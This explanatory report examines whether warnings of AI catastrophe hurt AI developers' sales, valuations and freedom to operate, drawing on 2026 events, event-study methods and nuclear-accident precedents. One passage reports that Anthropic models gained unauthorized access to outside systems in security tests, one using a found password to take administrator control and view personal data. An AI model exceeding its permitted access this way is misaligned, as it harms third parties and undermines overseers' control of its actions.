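# Does public alarm about AI catastrophe harm the companies that build AI?

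## What is being claimed, and what would count as harm?

AI developers are the companies that train the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of the people who run them have said publicly that the technology may one day kill everyone or permanently escape human control. In this report, a catastrophe warning is any statement of that kind, whoever makes it. Executives rarely talk about their own products this way, and observers disagree about how such warnings affect the business.

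Some think public alarm plainly harms AI companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders spent years telling people AI might replace them or worse, and now seem puzzled that people believed it. Others see the alarm as a sales pitch, because AI powerful enough to end the world must also be able to do routine business work such as accounting. Still others think candor about the risks earns trust. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, wrote that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

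These are all claims about money. Whether AI really is that dangerous is a separate question, and it matters here only where it changes what investors, customers or governments do.

### Who warns, and who has money at stake

Warnings of AI catastrophe came before the AI companies' products. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The best-known warning came in May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among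 the signatories, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

Public interest then declined, but the warnings continued. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that real danger had come much closer since (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Researchers use the term "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes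 extinction or a comparable disaster. Many readers took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Fewer noticed that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported.

Developers differ in how they talk about catastrophic risk. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that itself warns of catastrophe, found that Anthropic's leaders raised extreme risks regularly and unprompted, while Altman's tone had softened since 2023. Google DeepMind's leaders discussed the danger in interviews, but Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, said "The biggest risk could be missing out." At Meta, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, called the fear of extinction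 "complete B.S." Meta should have gained from its restraint if warnings mainly hurt the company that issues them, but it would have gained very little if they hurt everyone who builds AI.

Most of the insiders who warn also own shares. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reported Forbes estimates that Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion on the day Anthropic's stock began trading. Amodei and the other founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but nobody can enforce that promise. Ordinary savers also have a stake, or soon will, through the index funds in American retirement accounts, as Revell (2026) noted in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. Outside scientists usually have less money at stake. Campaign groups have their own interest, because donors give to causes that look urgent.

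### Warnings, slowdown calls and accidents

News reports about AI danger tend to group together events that should have different commercial effects. Hubinger's post was only a warning, and it did not cancel any orders, delay any models or change any laws. A warning can affect a company's business only by changing what people believe, and it encourages them to believe both that the product is dangerous and that it will become extraordinarily capable. An investor who mostly takes in the message about capability may pay more for the shares.

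A slowdown call is a demand that AI development slow or pause. Amodei made one on September 12, 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

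If developers act on a call to slow down, they release new models later and earn revenue from them later. But they also spend less on training, and a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too. Profits could therefore rise or fall.

Much depends on whether anyone expects the slowdown to happen and how large it would be. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). This is much weaker than asking for a slowdown now. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of its plan only if the whole industry joined. In an interview that Huamani quotes, Amodei likened AI progress to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, can now go 200, and might choose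 90. That is slower than possible but still 50% faster than before, so an investor could hear it as a promise of growth.

Accidents and misuse are a separate case because something has actually happened. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that in one case the model used a password it had found to take administrator control, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. An event like this has a date and a victim, so a court can assess damages and an insurer can receive a claim. It would hurt the company even if every executive had kept quiet about AI's risks for years, so the loss shouldn't be attributed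 to the warnings. Earlier warnings might still change how people react to an accident, for instance by making it look like the start of something worse.

### What a company is worth

An investor who buys a share buys a claim on profits that the company has not yet earned. A simple account of the price needs only a few ingredients:

value = the sum, over all future years t, of (chance the company is still free to operate in year t × expected profit in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

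Here r is the yearly return investors demand for tying up their money. It includes a risk premium, the extra return they want for holding something that does badly in bad times. Strictly, the chance of losing the freedom to operate belongs inside expected profit, but separating it makes the political part visible.

A hypothetical company that expects to earn $10 billion every year forever is worth $100 billion if investors demand a 10% annual return. If they become nervous and demand 11%, it is worth about $91 billion. If they still demand 10% but come to think there is a 1% chance each year that a government will permanently close the business, it is worth $90 billion. Neither change affects current sales. The effect is larger for a growing company. If profits were expected to grow 5% a year, the company would start at $200 billion, and the move from 10% to 11% would make it lose a sixth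 of its value instead of an eleventh. AI developers are an extreme case because most of the profits their shareholders hope for are years away, so modest changes in investors' nervousness or in politics could in principle change their value a lot.

Alarm can affect each part of this sum through customers, staff and insurers. Expected profit depends on customers, and Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few big ones, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. The company's computing commitments, which Mills put at $750 billion, are much harder to cut, and some require minimum payments whatever the demand, so a small loss of sales would greatly reduce profit. Coxon's resignation is the obvious example of a developer losing a researcher because of alarm, though worried researchers may also prefer an employer that admits the danger. The company must also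 bear any losses that nobody will insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Investors set r, and they may demand a higher return from a developer because they fear an accident or because they doubt that management will put their returns first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the stock lower. A chief executive who promises to slow down for safety gives investors another reason to doubt management's priorities.

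Lawmakers, government agencies and courts control developers' freedom to operate. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, the product developers are spending the most to reach. Governments can also act without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June 2026 to argue against an export control. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum said of betting on the company. It would be easy to overstate the role of alarm in that dispute. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which is different from warning of extinction.

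On this account, a warning harms a company if it leaves the company with lower sales, less freedom or a lower value than it would have had without the warning. Share price movements alone can't establish this, because without the warning the price might have fallen anyway or risen further. Unpopularity counts as harm once it changes what people buy, how they vote or what officials permit.

### One company, all developers, or their suppliers

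Alarm about AI can harm developers as a group while helping the one that raises it. In an invented example, alarm shrinks total spending on AI by 5%, but the developer that raised it has the most careful reputation and increases its share of that spending from 20% to 22%. Its sales rise by 4.5%, while all other developers' combined sales fall by more than 7%. Because this is possible, evidence about one company cannot settle the question for all of them.

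Damage can also spread in the other direction, and a careful company could be harmed by a careless one. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious incident involving any advanced AI, even if its own models had no part in it, could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and lead to sweeping regulation.

Suppliers need separate treatment. Nvidia sells chips to developers and CoreWeave rents them computing time, so a developer's largest cost is a supplier's revenue. If a slowdown let developers spend less, their profits might stay roughly the same while suppliers lost a great deal. A drop in Nvidia's share price may therefore reflect what investors expect developers to spend, with very little bearing on what they expect developers to earn. This may make suppliers' share prices a poor proxy for developers' prospects, though they are tempting to use because suppliers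 have been publicly traded for longer than most developers.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Until recently, most developers had no public share price. A private company gets a valuation when it raises money, perhaps a few times a year, in negotiations with a small group of investors. After an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public, anyone can watch the price move. SpaceX, which is heavily invested in AI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, called Anthropic's listing the first by an exclusively AI company. That is true at least among the big American developers, since SpaceX also launches rockets, and Google and Meta earn most of their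 revenue from advertising. Coxon resigned before the listing, so Anthropic had no public share price at the time.

Before an IPO, an American company must file an S-1, which describes its finances, management and business risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and it published the document on October 26. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is a warning of catastrophe, but it is hard to interpret because the law requires companies to disclose risks, and a company that has listed a danger is better protected if shareholders later sue. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz thought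 Anthropic played the danger down in the document by mentioning extinction only briefly and in the language of a normal company.

For companies with a share price, the standard tool is the event study. The researcher first uses months of ordinary trading to estimate how a share usually moves with the market. Suppose it tends to move 1.5% for every 1% the market moves. If the market falls 2% on the day of some news, the share would be expected to fall 3%. If it falls 5% instead, the extra 2 percentage points are the abnormal return. The researcher attributes them to the news only if the share rarely strays that far from its expected move on days without news.

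Researchers normally get around that wobble by averaging over dozens or hundreds of similar events, but here there are only a handful. AI companies and their suppliers also make up so much of the American stock market that bad news for them drags down the whole market, so a researcher who subtracts the market's fall also subtracts part of the effect. Other news also coincided with these events. Amodei called for a slowdown on a Saturday, so American investors could not trade on it until Monday, and by then they had also read the rivals' endorsements and the president's reply. Tangermann noted that in November, in the week before Anthropic's debut, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal, and politicians who had campaigned against data centers were preparing to take control of Congress.

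The last difficulty is that sharp improvements in AI models give developers more reason to sound alarmed and also bring in customers and investors. Alarm and valuations could therefore rise together for years without either causing the other. This difficulty would remain even if share prices measured company value perfectly and no other news affected them during the week being studied.

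## Why might warnings of catastrophe damage a developer?

The argument that warnings hurt developers holds only if three claims are true. First, the people who buy AI, invest in it or govern it must hear the warnings and believe them. Second, they must respond by buying less AI, demanding a higher return for funding it, or restricting it. Third, the resulting loss must be larger than whatever developers gain from the attention.

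### What would have to be true

Showing that warnings reach people is easy but proves little. The view count on Jacob Coxon's resignation post, for instance, doesn't show how many readers the post persuaded. Better evidence would compare people who heard a warning with similar people who didn't, ideally in a randomized experiment. The harm also depends on who is persuaded. A developer could lose a large contract if a warning frightens a purchasing manager at a bank, but would lose almost nothing if it frightens a teenager with a free account. The manager might also decide that the bank should buy such powerful technology before its competitors do.

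Evidence that belief in the warnings changed behavior would differ for each route. Evidence of lost sales would be canceled contracts, or slower growth among the customers most exposed to the warnings. Evidence of a higher cost of capital would be investors paying less for the same expected profits. Evidence of harm through restriction would be a law or order that officials would not have adopted without the alarm. The alarm's effect on officials is hard to show because they usually have several motives, as they did for the restrictions they imposed in 2026.

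In the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of closure cut the value of a company with steady profits by a tenth. If warnings created that chance, the attention they attracted would have to raise profits by 11% in every future year to make up the loss. If profits were growing by 5% a year, the required increase would be 22%.

One speech surely raises the chance of closure by much less than that, but it also wins few customers. The developer that gives the speech gets most of the attention, while all developers bear the added risk of closure.

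### Huang and the investors

Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in January 2026 that warnings of catastrophe deter investment. "I think we've done a lot of damage," he said in a podcast interview, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), blaming respected people who had "painted a doomer narrative". In remarks that PC Gamer quotes, he complained that 90% of the messaging was about the end of the world and that "we're scaring people from making investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. He conceded that the pessimists said many sensible things and, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*, called it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side.

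Huang made a second complaint in the same interview that is in tension with the first. He said that company chiefs who describe the end of the world to governments are inviting rules that would "suffocate startups". Startups compete with the big developers, so if he is right, the warnings protect the companies that issue them. One of the hosts asked whether the goal was regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to their own advantage. Huang said he couldn't guess the chiefs' motives but called their intentions "deeply conflicted".

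Huang had a financial stake too. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* pointed out that his fortune had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began. When he spoke of harm to "the industry", he may have meant losses mainly to suppliers like Nvidia.

If Huang meant that alarm was driving investors away, events in 2026 contradict him. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, a month after the interview, at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. With its IPO in November, it raised more than $110 billion in a year, even though its leaders often warn of extreme risks. Huang told No Priors that he was proud the industry had been able "to invest very aggressively", although people had talked of slowing it down only two years earlier. In May he said, in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), that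 use of Nvidia's chips was "going through the roof" and that chips sold four or five years earlier were rising in price "faster than good wine". Buyers would be unlikely to bid up the price of old chips if they expected governments to halt AI soon.

These figures don't rule out the weaker claim that investment would have been higher without the alarm, or that fear kept money away from the work that makes AI safer. If alarm cut investment by 5% in a year when it would otherwise have doubled, the published total would still rise by 90%. Detecting such a loss would require comparing investors who took the warnings seriously with similar investors who did not, and Huang offered no such comparison.

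Huang later shifted his argument from investors to workers. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported his view that the warnings would backfire if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers just when the United States needed more of them. A shortage of engineers would raise developers' costs. But a student who avoids programming is probably worried that AI will take the job, since fear of extinction is no reason to choose a different career.

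### Sacks and the voters

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said on the *All-In* podcast that AI chiefs were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public." Axios connected the remark to several recent statements, most of them unrelated to extinction. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out huge numbers of white-collar jobs and said he couldn't rule out that Claude was conscious. Altman had said that people would one day pay for AI as they pay for a utility. Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, had predicted that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters.

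Sacks may well have been right that such talk frightens people. But that fear is weak evidence about the effect of catastrophe warnings, because someone who expects to lose a job has a much more personal reason to want AI restricted than someone who has heard that it might end the world. If voters turn against AI after hearing both messages, their opposition cannot be attributed entirely to the talk of extinction.

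Axios judged that portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, helps a company raise money but is "a scary pitch to consumers". A developer that sells mainly to businesses might accept that tradeoff, but consumers are also voters. Several AI chiefs told Axios privately that they feared a backlash strong enough to power a "ban AI" movement heading into 2028. Their worry is better evidence for the argument than Sacks's remark, because they are well placed to know their own business and their private comments could not serve as publicity.

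### If people really believed it

Some people who take the danger seriously also argue that the warnings are bad for business, usually in reply to the charge that talk of extinction is a sales trick. They say governments would probably shut the industry down if the public came to believe that AI was likely to destroy the world. Societies would make far greater sacrifices to prevent extinction than to save translators' jobs or remove racial bias from image generators, so a company that wanted to distract its critics would be foolish to do it by warning of extinction.

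Warnings of catastrophe seem likely to damage a developer if the public fully believes them. But many people find the idea of catastrophe so outlandish that they take the warnings for corporate boasting. They never consider what voters would do if they believed the warnings, which may be why it seems obvious to them that the warnings are a sales trick. An executive who expects this reaction can talk about extinction without much fear that the company will be shut down.

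As belief in the warnings spreads, the damage to developers might stay near zero for years and then arrive suddenly, perhaps after an accident made the warnings credible. A public that half believes the warnings might do developers little harm, or even buy more from them, but a fully convinced public could put them out of business. Investors could still price in that risk beforehand. An investor who saw a 5% chance that public opinion would soon turn and force a company to close for good would value it about 5% lower today, even if its sales were booming.

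### What happened to nuclear utilities

Nuclear power offers a test of whether fear can hurt an industry, because the public feared rare disasters and a few accidents with clear dates focused that fear. Economists have run event studies on electric utilities after the three best-known accidents. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examines the partial failure of a reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) covers both that accident and the Soviet disaster of April 1986. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) compares four countries after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in March 2011.

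| Accident and period | Study | Companies with nuclear plants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, five weeks | Bowen and colleagues, as Aktar reports them | US utilities at least 20% nuclear: −6.6% | All 83 utilities in the sample: −4% |
| Chernobyl, three days | Aktar | 6 US utilities more than 40% nuclear: −2.64% | 37 US utilities with no nuclear power: −0.24%* |
| Fukushima, one week | Ferstl and colleagues | 9 in Japan: −9.9% | 1 alternative energy firm: +3.2%* |
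| | | 2 in Germany: −6.4% | 8 alternative energy firms: +39.6% |
| | | 1 in France: −6.3% | 1 alternative energy firm: +13.4% |
| | | 17 in the US: −3.2%* | 7 alternative energy firms: −0.5%* |

All figures are average abnormal returns. An asterisk marks a result that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

After nuclear accidents, companies with more nuclear power generally lost more. According to Ferstl and colleagues, Hill and Schneeweis compared 34 nuclear utilities with 30 others after Three Mile Island and found a statistically significant loss only among the nuclear ones. In Japan, *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* found that shares in utilities with nuclear plants fell more sharply than shares in those without.

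After the Fukushima accident, shares in Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, fell far more than those of other utilities, though theirs fell too. Excluding Tokyo Electric shrinks the average abnormal return in Japan from −9.9% to −3.0%, which implies that its own was about −65%. After Three Mile Island, utilities whose reactors came from the same manufacturer as the damaged one lost 6.9%, hardly more than heavily nuclear utilities in general. Investors seem to have marked down nuclear power as a whole more than they marked down that particular reactor design.

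Chen, Linke and Zumwalt dispute that the Three Mile Island accident hurt utilities other than the plant's owner. In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1983), they followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks before and after the accident and found a negligible effect on all of them. A later version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986), reports no abnormal returns even for the plant's owner after adjusting for changes in risk.

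This test was probably not sensitive enough to detect the effect Bowen and colleagues found. It measures an average shift over more than a year, and a 6.6% loss spread over 60 weeks is only about 0.1% a week, while the nuclear group's returns typically varied by about 2% a week. The test also failed to detect a loss at an owner that had cut its dividend and told shareholders it faced bankruptcy without government help.

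Chernobyl is the most useful of the three accidents for thinking about warnings. It did no damage to any American plant, and almost all American reactors had a different basic design, but American utilities lost about $7 billion in market value in three days. In Aktar's results, utilities that were building nuclear plants lost 4.5%, and those already in trouble with regulators lost 5.59%, more than twice as much as the most heavily nuclear group. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no detectable difference. This pattern suggests that investors expected officials to get tougher on the whole industry. If they had mainly feared a similar accident in the United States, companies with reactors near cities should have lost more.

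Germany's response to the Fukushima disaster shows the role of governments more clearly. Three days after the earthquake that led to the disaster, the German government announced the immediate shutdown of almost half the country's reactors. *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) found that German nuclear and conventional energy companies lost 3.5% over 20 trading days, while renewable energy companies gained 17.9%. American investors had seen the same pictures from Japan and shared the fear, but their government ordered no shutdowns, and American energy companies were unaffected.

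German shareholders as a group also lost little, because nuclear and conventional energy companies lost about €2.1 billion of value while renewable companies gained about €1.9 billion. Alarm about AI could similarly shift value from one company to another if customers had an alternative, such as a developer with a safer reputation. A ban covering every developer would remove that alternative.

The studies also bear on whether fear makes capital more expensive. According to Aktar's review, *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that bond investors demanded a higher risk premium from all electric utilities after the accident, especially nuclear ones. This is direct evidence that an accident at one company can raise borrowing costs for its whole industry. The evidence from Chernobyl is weaker. *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility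 stock prices* (Fields and Janjigian, 1989) found losses over 20 days but, as Ferstl and colleagues report, no significant change in the riskiness of the shares.

### From accidents to speeches

All these studies measure reactions to accidents, and governments often responded with new rules. After Three Mile Island, Bowen and colleagues note, utilities canceled several proposed plants, and regulators tightened safety rules and delayed approvals for finished ones. Shareholders had good reason to expect such costs as soon as they heard the news. When an AI executive says that the technology might kill everyone, no accident has happened and regulators don't have to act. Investors have to guess whether anyone will believe the executive and whether that belief will have any effect.

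A closer nuclear parallel would be a speech by an opponent of nuclear power, or a utility chief's admission that a reactor might melt down, but none of these studies measured how share prices react to either. *Stock Market Reaction to Nuclear Reactor Failures* (Rothwell, 1989) studied the nearest thing to a false alarm, automatic reactor shutdowns after equipment failures between 1978 and 1985. The owner's shares fell by 0.24% after two trading days, relative to other nuclear utilities, and gained the same amount four trading days later. Investors soon got over a scare that led to nothing, and they may treat a warning the same way if no accident or law follows it.

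The wider decline of nuclear power had causes besides fear of accidents. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* reports that American utilities canceled orders for 117 nuclear plants between 1972 and 1990. That period began seven years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the cancellations should not all be attributed to public alarm.

The nuclear record gives a rough sense of scale. If the worst reactor accident ever took about 2% off the value of American utilities, a speech about AI might be expected to do less to a developer. That comparison could mislead, because a utility had steady sales and could often charge its customers more when its costs rose, while a developer's value depends on profits that are years away and on permission to build systems that don't yet exist. But a real loss of 1% or 2% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary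 movements in AI share prices.

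## Are the warnings good marketing?

Warnings about AI could work as marketing because the ability that would make a system dangerous is often the ability customers want. A program that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the holes in the bank's defenses. A utility, by contrast, has nothing to gain by advertising that its reactor might melt down, because a dangerous reactor makes no more electricity than a safe one. Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, mocks developers by imagining Ford publishing a slick report about its pickup trucks bursting into flames. But the risk of fire doesn't make a truck more appealing to buyers, so the comparison misses how warnings might help a company sell AI.

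After the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that people who hear AI could end human existence will worry that any business, agency or classroom without it will fall behind, and that officials will worry about losing to China. Other critics see further benefits. Warnings bring press coverage, and Jones (2026) remarks in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that ordinary companies would pay a lot for a tenth of it. Warnings may also bring capital. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology that could destroy everyone sounds worth a massive share of society's resources. Warnings also let the speaker pose as the only supplier careful enough to trust.

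The critics tend to confuse the claim that executives issue warnings to make money with the claim that the warnings do make money. Only the second matters for a developer's prospects, and it could be true even if the warnings are sincere. Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec thought so too, and that she suggested developers may be showing off their models' abilities without meaning to.

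The usual replies mostly address the first claim, that the danger was invented as marketing. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post of February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have campaigned against building such systems, write in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that they told Altman and Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They add that a profitable warning can still be true. These early warnings make the first claim hard to believe, but a belief someone held before starting a company can still help the company raise money later.

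### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Critics first called such warnings marketing years before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in fairly coherent English, but withheld the full version and released one 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. The section explaining why it was too risky to publish ends with the words "we're hiring". The full model was modest by later standards. It often needed a few tries to write a good passage, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

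Within weeks, KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI had withheld the model to win coverage, knowing that reporters like a story about dangerous AI. The company had given journalists access to the model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. According to a retrospective by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as deliberate hype, while people working on AI policy largely approved of it.

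Delaying the full release of GPT-2 brought OpenAI attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said the company had "catapulted itself into the public eye". When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That doesn't prove the delay was a publicity stunt, because OpenAI had described it from the start as an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. But OpenAI lost no sales by waiting, because it had no commercial product at the time.

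Anthropic had much more to sell when it did something similar in April 2026. It announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. This time outsiders could check some of the evidence. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed the flaw.

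The restriction also worked as a sales channel. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations. It promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A software company would normally be glad to get its newest product into so many large firms, with a public explanation of why they urgently needed it.

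Altman called the message "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that a month after the Mythos announcement, Altman's company, OpenAI, opened its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI may have been copying a successful promotion, or it may have built something with the same risks. Both explanations fit, since one outside test found similar results for the two companies' models.

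The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, wrote that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played", because openly available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. Two months later, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the announcement, and that the company had added some guardrails and put the model on sale. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this strength widely, once it had safeguards, so the later release would also be expected if the danger was real. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and the delay reasonable.

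Defenders of the developers say that holding back a finished model and paying for safety research are expensive ways to advertise. But the cost varies. A company that gives away use of its own model spends less than the list price, and a developer short of computing power might lose few sales by limiting access.

Neither GPT-2 nor Mythos involved a catastrophe warning. OpenAI feared spam and fake news, and Anthropic feared cyberattacks. Both companies were also warning about a product that existed, whereas extinction warnings usually concern systems that nobody can buy yet. If Mythos won Anthropic customers, the security flaws it found may have impressed them, and they may not have cared about the company's warnings of catastrophe.

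### The essay and the $30 billion

Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" is a better test because it did warn of catastrophe. The essay, about 20,000 words long, appeared on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Seventeen days later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the timing is "not coincidental" and calls the essay a "pitch deck", the slides founders show to investors. It describes the claim that the technology is the most consequential in history as both a caution and "an investor's dream", and the claim that Anthropic is the responsible developer as both a moral one and "a competitive moat", an advantage that rivals would struggle to copy.

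The timing of the funding round is evidence against this reading. On January 7, 19 days before the essay was published, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was already negotiating. The $350 billion price did not include the new money, and the investment firms GIC and Coatue planned to lead the round, which they did. The $380 billion valuation announced in February (Anthropic, 2026) includes the $30 billion raised in the round, so the price without the new money was still $350 billion.

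The amount raised did triple. Once a company has more or less agreed a price, keener investors ask for more shares, so the essay might still have helped. But two days after it appeared, Semafor's *Investors upped their AI bets, despite fears of bubble* (2026) reported that the round had already doubled to $20 billion because of strong demand. Large funds rarely commit billions because of something published two days earlier, so the essay could explain at most the last $10 billion. The final total also included part of an investment that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced earlier.

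Investors also had other news to act on. Anthropic said that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold annually for three years. Revenue from Claude Code, its programming tool, had more than doubled since the start of January, and the company had released a new leading model the week before the announcement. Coatue's founder, Philippe Laffont, praised Anthropic's focus on coding and business customers. GIC's Choo Yong Cheen mentioned "a new standard for safety", alongside performance and scale, but that is as much praise for the product's reliability as for any warning.

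OpenAI is a rough comparison. Semafor reported in the same item that the Japanese investor SoftBank was discussing investing another $30 billion in the company, though Altman had published no similar essay that week. The whole sector was attracting money, including from investors who had received no new warning about extinction.

The 17-day gap between the warning and the funding round could easily be chance. If a company publishes one prominent warning a month and raises money on unrelated dates, a funding round will come about 15 days after the latest warning on average. The New Republic describes Anthropic as regularly issuing such warnings, and finds a second pairing in the spring, when news of another large fundraising appeared on the same day as a warning from Jack Clark. When warnings are this regular, some will come shortly before Anthropic's fundraising whether or not they affect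 it.

### Tobacco, rules and cybersecurity products

Warnings could also benefit AI companies by shaping regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI developers with cigarette companies. In December 1953 tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to cast doubt on evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives achieved the same end by instead drawing attention to enormous future harm, which made present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggested that only the companies building the technology could control it.

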